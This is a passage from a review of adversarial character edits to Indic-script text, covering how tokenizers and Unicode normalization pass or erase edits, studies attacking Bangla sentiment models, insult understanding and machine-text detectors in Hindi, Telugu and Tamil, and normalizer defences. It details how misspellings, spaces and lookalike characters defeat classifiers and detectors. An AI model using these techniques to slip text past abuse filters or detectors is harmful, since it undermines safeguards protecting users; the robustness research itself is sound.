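The tokenizer checks whether a whole word is in its vocabulary before building it from smaller pieces. Changing two of the word's 24 bytes is enough to make that check fail. Shravan does not give the split for the misspelling. If the pieces were वी, द्या and लय, the model would receive three vectors, none of them for "school", and the last would be for लय, a real word meaning "rhythm".

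*NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026), a study of sentiment analysis in Nepali, shows how the tokenizer for NepBERTa, a Nepali language model, splits the same words under two settings. One setting deletes certain marks before splitting the text, and the other keeps them.

| Word | Tokens with all marks | Tokens after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| नेपालको ("of Nepal") | नेपालको | नपा, लको |
| अत्यन्तै ("extremely") | अत्यन्तै | अत, यन, त |
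| राजनीति ("politics") | राजनीति | राजनीति |

The software deleted one vowel sign from नेपालको, which became two tokens, and two viramas and a vowel sign from अत्यन्तै, which became three. An attacker who deleted the same marks by hand would give the model the same tokens.

NepBERTa's tokenizer uses WordPiece, which takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the remainder. An edit near the start should therefore change the split of more of the word than an edit near the end, which may leave a long first piece intact. This prediction follows from the algorithm but needs testing on Indic text. If it holds, an attacker could use it to choose which mark to change.

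### What named models do to their input

GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight large language model, has the best-documented treatment of altered Indic text. Its tokenizer has the same structure as o200k_base, the OpenAI tokenizer that Shravan adapted. Shravan encoded and decoded 1,000 sentences in eleven Indian languages and recovered the original bytes every time. He attributes this to parts of o200k_base that he left unchanged.

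A tokenizer that normalized its input would change some texts. For example, it would return a ड़ typed as U+095C as U+0921 U+093C. The 1,000 sentences alone are weak evidence that GPT-OSS-120B does not normalize, because text already in NFC would come back unchanged either way. The design of the inherited parts is stronger evidence. The tokenizer therefore passes every edit described so far on to the model, including the invisible ones.

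Shravan also tested hidden characters, such as zero-width spaces. None of the byte-level BPE tokenizers he tested detected or removed them, and he considers this the job of the application around the model. A chat service, for example, could remove them from a message before GPT-OSS-120B receives it.

MuRIL is a Google model for 16 Indian languages and English. Khanuja, Bansal and colleagues (2021) write in *MuRIL* that they preserved letter case so that their software would not strip accents, which here include Indic marks. Changes to vowel signs, viramas and nuktas therefore reach the model. The paper does not mention Unicode normalization, so it is unclear whether the two encodings of बड़ा (*baṛā*, "big") give the same tokens.

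MuRIL is one of the four models that Ghosh and colleagues attacked in their main tests. For the other three (mBERT, XLM-R and IndicBERTv2), they do not describe how the software prepares text. They also do not specify which version of mBERT they used, although Google released a "cased" and an "uncased" version that treat accents differently. It is therefore unclear here whether these three models normalize text to NFC, to NFKC (which also applies compatibility mappings), or not at all.

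Anyone who can run a model's tokenizer can check this by giving it बड़ा in both encodings. If the token IDs match, the software has normalized the text or otherwise removed the difference.

Two other tokenizers have clearer documentation. Shahriar and Barbosa (2024), in *Improving Bengali and Hindi Large Language Models*, apply NFKC and keep all the vowel signs. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a byte-level tokenizer that normalizes to NFC. A developer therefore cannot tell from the term "byte-level" whether a system normalizes text.

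The table shows which edits survive each treatment. NFC and NFKC have the same effect on all of these examples. The last column shows the treatment that uncased BERT models use.

| Edit | No normalization | NFC or NFKC | Accent stripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ड़ stored as one code point instead of two | reaches the model | undone | undone, but the dot disappears too |
| किताब to कीताब (short *i* to long) | reaches the model | reaches the model | reaches the model |
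| कुल to कूल (short *u* to long) | reaches the model | reaches the model | erased |
| हिन्दी to हिनदी (virama deleted) | reaches the model | reaches the model | erased |
| बड़ा to बडा (dot deleted) | reaches the model | reaches the model | erased |
| आ built from अ and ा | reaches the model | reaches the model | reaches the model |
| joiner added | reaches the model | reaches the model | reaches the model unless another step removes it |

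GPT-OSS-120B belongs in the first column and Shahriar and Barbosa's tokenizer in the second. MuRIL belongs in one of the first two. A swap of one consonant for another survives all three treatments. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, replacing the ब of बेकार (*bekār*, "useless") with the similar letter व changed a model's classification of a book review from 99.35% negative to 87.95% positive.

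### Accent stripping

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, had an uncased English version that ignored capital letters and accents, so "café" and "cafe" gave the same tokens. To remove accents, its software decomposes the text and deletes every character in Unicode's class of nonspacing marks, which normally take up no width of their own.

In Devanagari, that class includes the virama, the nukta, the anusvara, the candrabindu and the vowel signs for *u*, *ū*, *ṛ*, *e* and *ai*. The signs for *ā*, *i*, *ī*, *o* and *au* are spacing marks, so they stay.

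| Hindi words | After accent stripping | Result |
|---|---|---|
| कुल ("total"), कूल ("shore"), कल ("yesterday" or "tomorrow") | कल | merged |
| कर्म ("deed"), क्रम ("order") | करम | merged |
| में ("in"), मैं ("I") | म | merged |
| है ("is"), हैं ("are"), हूँ ("am") | ह | merged |
| ज़लील ("contemptible"), जलील ("glorious") | जलील | merged |
| दिन ("day"), दीन ("poor") | दिन, दीन | still different |
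| हिन्दी, हिंदी (both "Hindi") | हिनदी, हिदी | still different |

Accent stripping blocks some attacks completely. Moving the virama to turn कर्म into क्रम has no effect, because the model receives करम for both. But stripping also merges the Hindi word for "in" with the word for "I", and an insult with a word of praise. The two accepted spellings of "Hindi" still reach the model as different strings.

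The effect depends on the script. In Tamil, the sign for long *ī* is a nonspacing mark but the sign for short *i* is not, so a tokenizer that strips nonspacing marks deletes only the long sign. Swapping the two signs would still change the model's input.

Developers can turn on accent stripping by accident. Baral and colleagues examined three Nepali BERT models published without a tokenizer configuration file. When that file is missing, the transformers library defaults to the uncased setting, which deleted about 44.5% of the Devanagari combining marks in their text. Only 35% to 37% of words reached the models intact, and the average number of tokens per word rose from 1.20–1.27 to 1.95–2.04.

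Each model was trained twice to classify sentiment, once with the default setting and once with all the marks restored. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each class equal weight.

| Model | Marks deleted | Marks kept | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NepBERTa | 0.793 | 0.877 | +0.084 |
| Rajan's NepaliBERT | 0.739 | 0.788 | +0.049 |
| Shushant's nepaliBERT | 0.817 | 0.721 | −0.095 |

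Restoring nonspacing marks to the text made Shushant's model less accurate, apparently because its original training text had also lost them. Baral and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in 600 sentences and asked each model to fill them in. Shushant's model got 65.0% right without the marks and 7.1% with them, while NepBERTa got 20.5% without them and 51.8% with them. Turning off accent stripping in an existing model can therefore do as much harm as leaving it on.

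Shushant's model still reached 0.817 on text without those marks, so the remaining letters carry enough information for much of this task. Three-class sentiment classification is a forgiving test, though, because a model can often rely on a few strongly worded terms. Abuse detection may depend more on single words such as ज़लील.

*Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) argues generally against stripping diacritics. It reports that the tokenizers of LLaMA, mBERT and XLM-R needed two to four times as many tokens for Arabic and Hebrew text with diacritics as without them, and often split letters from their marks. Arabic and Hebrew writers usually leave out most vowel marks, so stripping them produces normal text, whereas removing the *u* sign from Hindi produces a misspelling or another word.

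### How badly the vocabularies fit

Tokenizers also split unaltered Indic words in unhelpful places. *MorphTok* (Brahma, Karthika and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Hindi word खुलता (*khultā*, "opens"), formed from the root खुल and the ending ता. BPE splits it into खु, which means nothing, and लता, which means "climbing plant".

Shahriar and Barbosa found similar splits in Bengali with WordPiece. Their example অকাজ (*akāj*, "useless act") is কাজ ("act") with a negative prefix, but WordPiece cuts it between the *k* and its vowel sign, even if কাজ is in the vocabulary. It also cuts গণপরিবহনের ("of public transport") into four pieces, none of which is a root or an ending. Their own tokenizer uses the Unigram method, which picks the most probable split of the whole word, and it separates "public transport" from the ending that means "of".

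Some tokenizers separate letters from marks before BPE begins. According to *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, the rule from OpenAI's GPT-2 treats Indic vowel signs as non-letters and splits words at them. Letters and marks alternate in हिन्दी, so this rule would split it into six chunks. BPE joins pieces only within a chunk, so the vocabulary could never include even the syllable हि. The paper's own tokenizer keeps letters and marks together.

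*Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System for Indic to Indic Languages* (2023) notes that the older Moses tokenizer, a standard tool for European languages, also splits the halant and the nukta into separate tokens. The paper's translation system uses a corrected version that rejoins them to the surrounding word.

A common measure of fit is the average number of tokens per word. Shravan counted it on the same 2,009 sentences in each language.

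| Tokenizer | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.24 | 1.39 | 1.68 | 2.36 | 4.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.33 | 3.15 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.26 | 4.75 | 7.10 | 10.00 | 13.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.24 | 2.67 | 7.99 | 12.28 | 16.78 |

Tokenizers handle Hindi much more efficiently than Odia, which is rarer in training text. Part of the gap between languages comes from grammar. Tamil, for example, attaches many endings to one word, so some extra tokens are reasonable. But grammar cannot explain why Llama 3.1 uses more than three times as many tokens as Gemma 3 for the same Bengali sentences.

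Splitting words into many pieces is associated with worse results in some tasks. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026), a survey, describes research in which MuRIL and XLM-R split words from low-resource languages too finely, which led to poor tagging.

It is less clear whether heavy splitting makes a model easier to attack. If a common Hindi word is one token, a single edit can replace it with several unfamiliar tokens, whereas the same edit may change only one or two tokens of a word already split into ten. The model that splits the word more probably handles the original less well, but it also has less performance to lose from the edit. A fair test would compare models that differ only in their tokenizers, and Ghosh and colleagues' four models differ in many other ways.

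Accepted spelling variants also take up space in the vocabulary. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages*, a 2025 study of 17 Indic languages, gives the example of अन्दर (*andar*, "inside"), which many people write अंदर. A Unigram tokenizer trained on text with standardized spelling used 1.663 tokens per word, compared with 1.695 without standardization. The difference is only about 2%, but it was consistent across languages and vocabulary sizes. If only one spelling is common enough to have its own token, the writer's choice of spelling changes the tokens the model receives.

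### Spaces inside Bangla words

Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, tested a cruder edit, putting spaces between the characters of a word. They asked five language models what each of 53 Bangla insults meant, writing each question as a message from a student who said someone had called him that. Annotators judged whether the model explained the meaning correctly.

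| Model | Normal spelling | With spaces | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 90.57% | 64.15% | −26.42 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 94.34% | 71.70% | −22.64 |
| qwen3.7-flash | 90.57% | 77.36% | −13.21 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 90.57% | 88.68% | −1.89 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.25% | 79.25% | 0.00 |
| Average | 89.06% | 76.23% | −12.83 |

The average score fell by 12.83 points, but almost all of the loss came from three models. The score of DeepSeek's model fell by the equivalent of one insult out of 53, and gpt-oss-120b's score did not change. These are small or inexpensive models, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

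Habib and colleagues blame the tokenizers, arguing that the spaces stop Bangla characters from joining into familiar tokens. This is plausible, but they did not compare or vary tokenizers, and the result for gpt-oss-120b is evidence against a simple version of the explanation. That model's tokenizer averages 2.33 tokens per Bengali word, so it normally joins characters, and spaces should disrupt that too.

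They also conclude that models cope with added spaces far better in English, but English scores still fell 9.43 points, from 96.98% to 87.55%, only 3.40 points less than the drop in Bangla. Most of the 11.32-point gap between the languages on spaced text existed before the spaces were added.

The edit may also be harder on Bangla readers. A space between a consonant and its vowel sign often produces a dotted circle, and the word would be much easier to read if the space fell between whole syllables. Habib and colleagues describe the spaces as arbitrary and do not report how well people understood the altered words, so some of the drop could come from text that was hard for anyone to read.

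### Bytes, characters and syllables

ByT5, a model from Google, reads single bytes instead of subwords. It splits विद्यालय into 24 tokens, and changing the first vowel sign from short to long alters two of them. Swapping short *u* for long *u* alters only one, because U+0941 and U+0942 differ only in their last byte. No edit can produce an unknown token, but the input is longer than with subwords, and the model has to learn which bytes form a word.

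Brahma and colleagues found some evidence that byte-level models suit fine-grained work on Indic spelling. They trained ByT5 and a related subword model, mT5, to split Hindi and Marathi words into roots and endings, and ByT5 did better. The task did not involve altered text.

Unlike ByT5, GPT-OSS-120B and other byte-level BPE models join common byte sequences into larger tokens and use single bytes only where no larger token in the vocabulary fits. Shravan's extreme case is Mistral's Tekken tokenizer, which has no Odia tokens. It splits a 37-character Odia sentence into 99 tokens, while Shravan's own tokenizer produces 21.

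Shahriar and Barbosa tried a character-level model, in which a small neural network combines the characters of each word into one vector. An edit changes one of the network's inputs, but the word still gets a single vector, which can stay close to the original. They report that this model and their Unigram model both outperformed BERT with WordPiece in Bengali and Hindi. Their evaluation included Bengali news text in which they replaced words with common misspellings.

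Brahma and colleagues' Constrained BPE moves towards syllables by attaching each vowel sign to the character before it from the start. In their examples, the nukta and the virama stay attached to their letters too. Ordinary BPE on characters starts from separate code points and uses part of its vocabulary to join letters to their vowel signs. Merges that did only this made up 10.76% of the total with 8,000 merges and 5.43% with 32,000.

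The table shows the starting units for कार्यालय (*kāryālay*, "office") and the effect of deleting its virama.

| Unit | Starting units | Number | After deleting the virama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | three for each code point | 24 | three bytes disappear |
| Code points | क, ा, र, ्, य, ा, ल, य | 8 | one code point disappears |
| Constrained BPE | का, र्, या, ल, य | 5 | र् becomes र |
| Written syllables | का, र्या, ल, य | 4 | र्या becomes र and या |

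Constrained BPE is only partly syllabic because it splits the conjunct र्य. A tokenizer based on full written syllables would keep र्या together, but it would need an entry for every combination of consonants and vowel sign. Many of these would be rare, and an edit that produced a rare one would still give the model a poorly trained vector.

Starting from larger units reduced the number of tokens per word by 1.68%, and translation quality stayed the same or improved. Brahma and colleagues did not test misspelled or altered words. Constrained BPE still merges its units into longer tokens, so a common word can become a single token that one changed mark splits into pieces. Its main protection is that the pieces start with a letter, whereas ordinary BPE can leave a vowel sign on its own.

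## Evidence from Bangla, Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Tibetan studies

The sound-based edits that Ghosh and colleagues tried in twelve Indian languages change single letters and vowel signs. Other robustness studies of these scripts often replace whole words, rewrite sentences or add typing errors, and only some of those changes alter a vowel sign, a conjunct or a nukta.

### Replacing words in Bangla

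Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, attacked models that label Bangla comments as positive, negative or neutral. They wrote three attack recipes:

- **Paraphrase.** A Bangla language model rewrites the sentence.
- **Back-translation.** Software translates the sentence into English and back.
- **Word swap.** A program finds the words the classifier relies on most, then asks XLM-R to suggest replacements.

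They also ran two attacks from research on English. TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms, and BAE uses a BERT model to find words that fit the context.

The word swap looks for the altered sentence that does the most damage while keeping its meaning:

*x*ₐ = argmax *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*), subject to sim(*x*, *x*′) ≥ 0.7.

Here *x* is the original sentence, *y* its correct label and *f* the classifier. The loss *L* grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The function sim uses the multilingual model LaBSE to score how close two sentences are in meaning. The program may change at most 20% of the tokens.

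None of the five attacks targets characters. A suggested word could by chance differ from the original by one mark, as দিন ("day") and দীন ("poor") do, but the recipe isn't designed to find such pairs. One paraphrase also turned "pagol", typed in Latin letters, into পাগল ("mad"), which is a change of script rather than a change of mark.

The table gives the attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that an attack makes wrong. The first column is for one BanglaBERT model, attacked with texts from the dataset it was trained on. The second is the average for five models after adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data.

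| Attack | One BanglaBERT model | Five models after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 13.4% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 13.9% | 21.5% |
| Word swap | 30.5% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | – | 32.1% |
| BAE | – | 54.2% |

The word swap was the strongest of the three new recipes in the first test but almost useless in the second. The two tests used different models and datasets as well as different training, so the drop does not measure the effect of adversarial training alone.

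It is also unclear how many successful attacks preserved the meaning. Ahmed and colleagues relied on the automatic score, which they say can be too high for very short Bangla sentences, and no human readers checked the results. They acknowledge that one of their successful paraphrases changed the meaning.

### Why MuRIL held up better

Google's MuRIL resisted every attack at least as well as the other four models. The table shows attack success rates after adversarial training, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

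| Model | Paraphrase | Back-translation | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL | 9.2% | 12.8% | 20.6% | 40.2% |
| XLM-R | 15.5% | 23.1% | 29.9% | 50.5% |
| IndicBERTv2 | 16.7% | 21.9% | 33.0% | 57.7% |
| BanglaBERT | 16.3% | 23.4% | 37.4% | 58.6% |
| BanglishBERT | 18.9% | 26.3% | 39.6% | 64.2% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that training a model specifically on Bangla does not make it robust, and they describe the two Bangla-focused models, BanglaBERT and BanglishBERT, as the easiest to fool. The results support this for BanglishBERT, but IndicBERTv2 did about as badly as BanglaBERT, and slightly worse on paraphrases. MuRIL beat the next best model by 6.3 to 10.3 points on each of the four attacks in the table, although each figure comes from a single training run.

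They attribute MuRIL's better result to its broad vocabulary of word pieces. But XLM-R did worse with a larger vocabulary, about 250,000 entries to MuRIL's 197,000, so vocabulary size alone can't be the reason. The models also differ in training data and method.

MuRIL's advantage may not carry over to misspellings. A replaced word usually becomes familiar tokens with a different meaning, but a word with a wrong vowel sign may be split into rare fragments, so a model that handles replaced words well could still handle misspelled ones badly.

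### Disguising machine-written text

In *IndicDetect*, Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that classify texts as written by a person or a language model. They collected 84,000 texts in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, covering academic writing, news, creative writing and film reviews. GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the machine texts.

The seven attacks altered only machine-written text, to make it pass as human-written. Four of them, paraphrasing, synonyms, extra spaces and paragraph breaks, do not change the spelling of the words that remain. The extra spaces only widen gaps between words, so they never separate a consonant from its vowel sign, whereas the spaces in Habib and colleagues' Bangla test could. The other three attacks are "perturbation", alternative spellings and misspellings.

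The perturbation attack sounds like the most relevant one because it is described as deleting characters at random. According to the main text, it deletes characters at a rate of 50% and respects syllable structure. But the formula in the appendix deletes each character with a probability of one half, regardless of its neighbours, which would leave most Hindi words unreadable.

The printed samples match neither account. The Hindi sample loses about ten short words, such as भी ("also") and तथा ("and"), while the remaining words keep their spelling. The Telugu and Tamil samples also lose whole words. If these samples are typical, the attack never changed a vowel sign or a virama on its own, so its scores don't measure the effect of such edits.

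### Where the misspellings came from

The misspelling attack uses a list of words and their wrong spellings for each language. It replaces every listed word in a text with one of its wrong spellings, chosen at random. Devalla and colleagues say in one place that the lists were compiled manually, but elsewhere that they gave a language model frequent words from their texts and asked it for plausible human errors.

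They print 24 sample misspellings, eight for each language. Sorted by what changes in the stored text, these come out as follows:

| What the misspelling changes | Hindi | Telugu | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| a vowel sign | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| a virama or conjunct | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| an anusvara | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a nukta | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| other letters, or a space | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both Hindi vowel edits replace a long vowel sign with a short one, giving महत्वपुर्ण for महत्वपूर्ण (*mahatvapūrṇ*, "important") and शहरिकरण for शहरीकरण (*śaharīkaraṇ*, "urbanization"). One virama edit removes the virama from विश्लेषण (*viśleṣaṇ*, "analysis"), giving विशलेषण, and another adds one to पर्यावरणीय (*paryāvaraṇīy*, "environmental"), giving पर्यावर्णीय. The Telugu సాంకెతికత has a short *e* where సాంకేతికత (*sāṅkētikata*, "technology") has a long one. The Tamil பூவியியல் has a long *u* where புவியியல்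 (*puviyiyal*, "geology") has a short one.

Because the samples are based on a list of whole words, they contain the same kinds of errors that people make and keep to valid syllable structure. None should therefore produce a dotted circle.

The third Hindi virama edit, महत्त्वपूर्ण, may not be a misspelling, since its double *t* comes from the Sanskrit *mahat* and *tva*. The list of alternative spellings, used for a separate attack, includes the same doubling in महत्त्व ("importance") as a legitimate variant.

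That second list is also flawed, because it includes forms with Sanskrit endings, such as विकासः for विकास (*vikās*, "development"), which would look out of place in a Hindi news report. The Tamil samples in the two lists are nearly identical, so it is hard to tell what separates a variant from a mistake in Tamil.

Devalla and colleagues normalized all their texts to NFC, so the data contained one encoding of each dotted letter before the attacks. None of the seven attacks switches between encodings, and none of the printed misspellings changes a nukta.

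### What the misspellings did to the detectors

Some detectors need no training. They use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. The table gives results for three of them. Scores are AUROC, the percentage chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so random guessing would score 50.

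| Detector | Hindi, unaltered | Hindi, misspelled | Telugu, unaltered | Telugu, misspelled | Tamil, unaltered | Tamil, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 61.8 | 12.4 | 83.5 | 52.0 | 84.1 | 13.6 |
| Binoculars | 76.0 | 13.6 | 86.2 | 47.8 | 89.9 | 14.5 |
| LRR | 77.7 | 74.2 | 55.1 | 84.1 | 47.1 | 94.3 |

A score near 13 means that the detector almost completely reversed the two groups, rating the misspelled machine texts as more human than the human texts. LRR, which compares two measures of predictability, did better on misspelled Telugu and Tamil than on normal text. An edit can therefore help one detector while making another much less accurate.

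For the second group, which learned from labelled examples, the table gives Hindi F1 scores. F1 combines the share of machine texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Misspelled | Alternative spellings | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Base | 92.4 | 92.4 | 20.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 |
| XLM-R Large | 96.0 | 94.5 | 21.9 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
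| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99.2 | 96.1 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 20.4 |

Devalla and colleagues label this score macro-F1, but it is probably the F1 score for the machine-written class alone. Macro-F1 averages the two classes, so it would be zero only if every text were misclassified, and the AUROC would then be zero too. One detector in their results has a score of 0.00 but an AUROC of 43.58.

The drop in F1 on misspelled Hindi overstates how much worse the detectors became at telling machine text from human text. XLM-R Large still had an AUROC of 98.8, so it ranked nearly all the machine texts above the human ones. Its F1 collapsed because the cut-off between "human" and "machine" was set on unaltered text, and the misspellings pushed most machine texts below it. A lower cut-off would catch many of them again. Qwen 2.5-7B lost more of its ability to rank the texts, with an AUROC of 81.0.

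Synonym replacement brought XLM-R Large down to 20.0 without misspelling anything, so wrong vowel signs and missing viramas can't be the only cause of the drops either. Replacing many words in a text seems to be enough to lower the score, whether the replacements are misspellings or ordinary words.

Performance dropped far more in Hindi than in the other languages. On misspelled text, XLM-R Large kept an F1 of 86.7 in Telugu and 72.8 in Tamil. Grammar may explain this more simply than a weakness specific to Devanagari. Hindi puts many of its grammatical markers in separate words, so a noun often appears in the same form as in the list. Telugu and Tamil attach endings to the noun, and a program that matches only whole words will miss those forms. The Hindi texts may therefore have contained more altered words.

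Some figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Fast-DetectGPT has an AUROC of exactly 79.25 after paragraph breaks in both Hindi and Telugu. For Binoculars in Hindi, alternative spellings and paragraph breaks give 5.72 and 5.71, although paragraph breaks hardly affected most other detectors. These matches may be coincidences or copying errors.

### Random character edits in Hindi

Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2026), in *TRIDENT and SHAKTI*, built a much larger Hindi collection called SHAKTI. It has 1,006,800 texts: 83,900 human texts, 503,400 from eight language models, and 419,500 altered machine texts. They altered the texts in five ways: rewriting, synonyms, extra spaces, misspellings and lookalike characters.

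Unlike the word lists in *IndicDetect*, their misspellings come from a program that inserts, deletes, substitutes or transposes characters in selected words. They describe these operations without giving a rule for keeping syllables intact. Agrahari and colleagues count about 171 characters in the average human text in SHAKTI, 44 of which are vowel signs. If machine texts are similar, an edit to a randomly chosen character would hit a vowel sign about a quarter of the time.

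Some of these edits would look like ordinary mistakes, such as कताब for किताब ("book"). But transposing the first two code points of किताब puts the vowel sign at the start of the word, with no consonant before it, which most software would display with a dotted circle. A classifier that fails on such text may be failing on something no person would type. To test vowel signs separately, a researcher would have to sort the edits by the character they changed and discard the malformed ones.

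The lookalike edit replaces characters according to a fixed list of similar-looking ones from the same script or another. Whether a replacement survives normalization depends on the pair. Replacing Devanagari ठ with Gurmukhi ਠ survives NFC, but if the list paired the two encodings of ड़, normalization would remove the edit. SHAKTI normalized its texts during cleaning, which would have undone this second kind of swap if normalization came after the attack.

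The TRIDENT detector translates a Hindi text into another language and back, then measures how much it has changed. Machine-written text is expected to change less. The simplest version labels a text machine-written if its similarity score is at least 0.875. On unaltered Hindi, this version was right 84% to 89% of the time, depending on the type of text, compared with 76% to 80% for XLM-R.

Misspellings could interfere with this method because a translation model will often treat सिमित as सीमित ("limited") and return the correct spelling. The round trip then changes the text more than it would have changed the clean version, which makes the detector more likely to classify it as human. Dozens of wrong vowel signs might shift the score noticeably, though a single one would barely affect it.

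### Comparing Tibetan syllables as pictures

*TSCheater* (December 2024), a study of attacks on Tibetan text classifiers, chooses its edits by appearance, whereas the studies described so far choose theirs by meaning, by plausibility or at random. It compares 18,833 Tibetan syllables as images and ranks them by visual similarity, so that an attack can replace a syllable with one that looks almost the same. This takes about 177 million pairwise comparisons, but they only have to be done once for each font.

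This measure suits an abugida better than edit distance. Edit distance treats every substituted code point alike, so changing रुपया ("rupee") to रूपया counts as much as changing its last vowel sign to a completely different one. An image comparison would measure only the small curl that separates रु from रू. It would also score आ and its two-part imitation as identical if the font draws them alike.

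The paper reports larger drops in accuracy with smaller edits than earlier Tibetan attacks. It also suggests that the method would transfer to other abugidas, including Devanagari, for which it gives an illustration but doesn't run an attack.

Transferring the Tibetan method to Hindi would take some work. Tibetan writers put a dot between syllables, so a program can split the text at the dots and look each syllable up. Hindi doesn't mark syllable boundaries, so the program would have to find them itself. Tibetan also stacks consonants without a virama, because Unicode gives the lower letters their own code points. A Tibetan attack therefore has no equivalent of deleting the virama from हिन्दी. A Devanagari ranking would also depend heavily on the font, because fonts draw conjuncts very differently.

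Similar appearance also doesn't guarantee that readers recover the right word. मेल ("agreement") and मैल ("dirt") differ by one stroke, so an image-based attack would rate either as an excellent substitute for the other.

### How far the results can be compared

| Study | Task | How it picks the edits | Edits to marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Bangla sentiment | queries the model, for the word-level attacks | none intended |
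| Devalla and colleagues | detecting machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil | fixed word lists | part of two attacks out of seven |
| Agrahari and colleagues | detecting machine-written Hindi | random or prompted edits, fixed list of lookalikes | by chance, among other character edits |
| *TSCheater* | Tibetan text classification | image similarity | many, as part of whole-syllable swaps |

The Bangla study and *IndicDetect* both found that replacing words generally does more harm than rewriting sentences. Replacing words with BAE flipped 54.2% of the Bangla models' correct answers, while paraphrasing flipped 15.3%. In Hindi, back-translation through Chinese barely affected the trained detectors, but they missed most machine-generated texts in which words had been misspelled or replaced with synonyms. The same pattern appears more weakly in Tamil and, for most detectors, in Telugu.

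The sizes of these effects are not directly comparable. The word-level attacks on Bangla query the model and keep the changes that make it perform worse, while the Hindi misspellings come from a fixed list that doesn't depend on the detector. With the same number of edits, a search should do more damage than a fixed list. The studies also use different metrics. Attack success rate excludes items the model got wrong before the attack, while F1 includes them.

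A wrong answer also means something different in each task. A comment that calls a film बेकार ("useless") is still negative when the word is misspelled, so a sentiment model should not change its answer. Misspellings are, however, some evidence that a person wrote a text, because people make more of them than language models do. A detector that leans towards "human" because of the misspelling सिमित is relying on a signal that is normally informative but that an attacker has faked. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether an abuse filter would make the same mistake.

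These experiments mostly use language models to write text or supply replacement words. *IndicDetect* used GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to write texts but did not test whether they could read the altered versions. It did test Qwen 2.5-7B on the misspellings, but only after fine-tuning it as a detector. Habib and colleagues tested five general-purpose models on altered Bangla words, but their edit inserted a space between characters, so a drop in scores cannot show the effect of changing a vowel sign, a conjunct or a nukta.

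## Defences and what they cost

A developer can clean a message before the classifier reads it, reject a message that breaks the rules of the script, or train the classifier to handle altered text. Each method stops some adversarial edits, but most also damage some legitimate text.

### Unicode normalization

Converting text to NFC is the easiest defence to start with. It merges the encodings that Unicode defines as equivalent, such as the two for ड़, without visibly changing the text. The developer has to convert the training data, incoming messages and any list of banned words to the same form.

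NFC leaves joiners, vowel letters built from parts and all visible edits unchanged. *Finite-state script normalization and processing utilities* (Johny, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2021) presents Nisaba, a Google library for ten South Asian scripts. Its "visual normalization" applies NFC and also replaces sequences from Unicode's "Do Not Use" tables and other web spellings that most software draws the same way as their replacements. For example, it deletes an *e* sign typed after the letter ऐ (*ai*), where many programs don't display the sign.

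Nisaba runs these rules as finite-state machines, which read a string one character at a time and move between a fixed set of states. For Devanagari, the NFC machine has 17 states and the visual normalization machine has 51,710, a rough sign of how much more it has to cover. The replacements should not bother readers, provided their software draws both versions the same way.

### Normalizers written for Indic scripts

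The Indic NLP Library has normalizers for Devanagari and eight other scripts. Kunchukuttan, in *Source code for indicnlp.normalize.indic_normalize*, writes most of the rules as plain replacements of one string with another. By default, the Devanagari normalizer:

- splits all eleven dotted letters that have their own code points into a letter and a nukta
- deletes every zero-width joiner and non-joiner
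- replaces a zero-width space with an ordinary space
- changes a colon after any Devanagari character into a visarga
- replaces the Marathi letter ॲ with ए

The normalizer removes the joiner edits that NFC misses. It does not repair आ built from अ and ा, although the Gurmukhi and Odia versions do repair such letters. It also never reorders marks, so a virama stored before a nukta stays before it.

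NFC joins each of ऩ, ऱ and ऴ into a single code point, while the library splits it into a letter and a nukta. If a developer cleans the training data with the library and the messages with NFC, Marathi words with the eyelash *r* in its current encoding will reach the model in an unfamiliar form. Running NFC as the last step on both the training data and the messages would fix this.

The colon rule repairs दु:ख, the lookalike spelling of दुःख ("sorrow"), but it also turns the label नाम: ("Name:") into नामः and the time १०:३० (10:30) into १०ः३०. The rule for zero-width spaces can make an attack worse, because it splits a word with one hidden inside it into two words, much as in Habib and colleagues' test with spaces inside Bangla insults.

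Kunchukuttan provides no setting that keeps the joiners, so the normalizer damages words that need them:

- Marathi दर्‍या ("valleys") becomes दर्या ("sea").
- Bengali র‍্যাশ ("rash") gets a hook above the য.
- Bengali khanda ta in its older encoding becomes an ordinary ত with a visible hasanta.

For Malayalam, the code converts old chillu encodings to the new ones before it deletes the joiners, which preserves most of these words. The three encodings of എന്റെ ("my") still remain different strings. A narrower rule for all scripts would delete only joiners that are not next to a virama. It would clean up कमल ("lotus") without changing दर्‍या, but would miss a joiner inserted next to the virama in हिन्दी.

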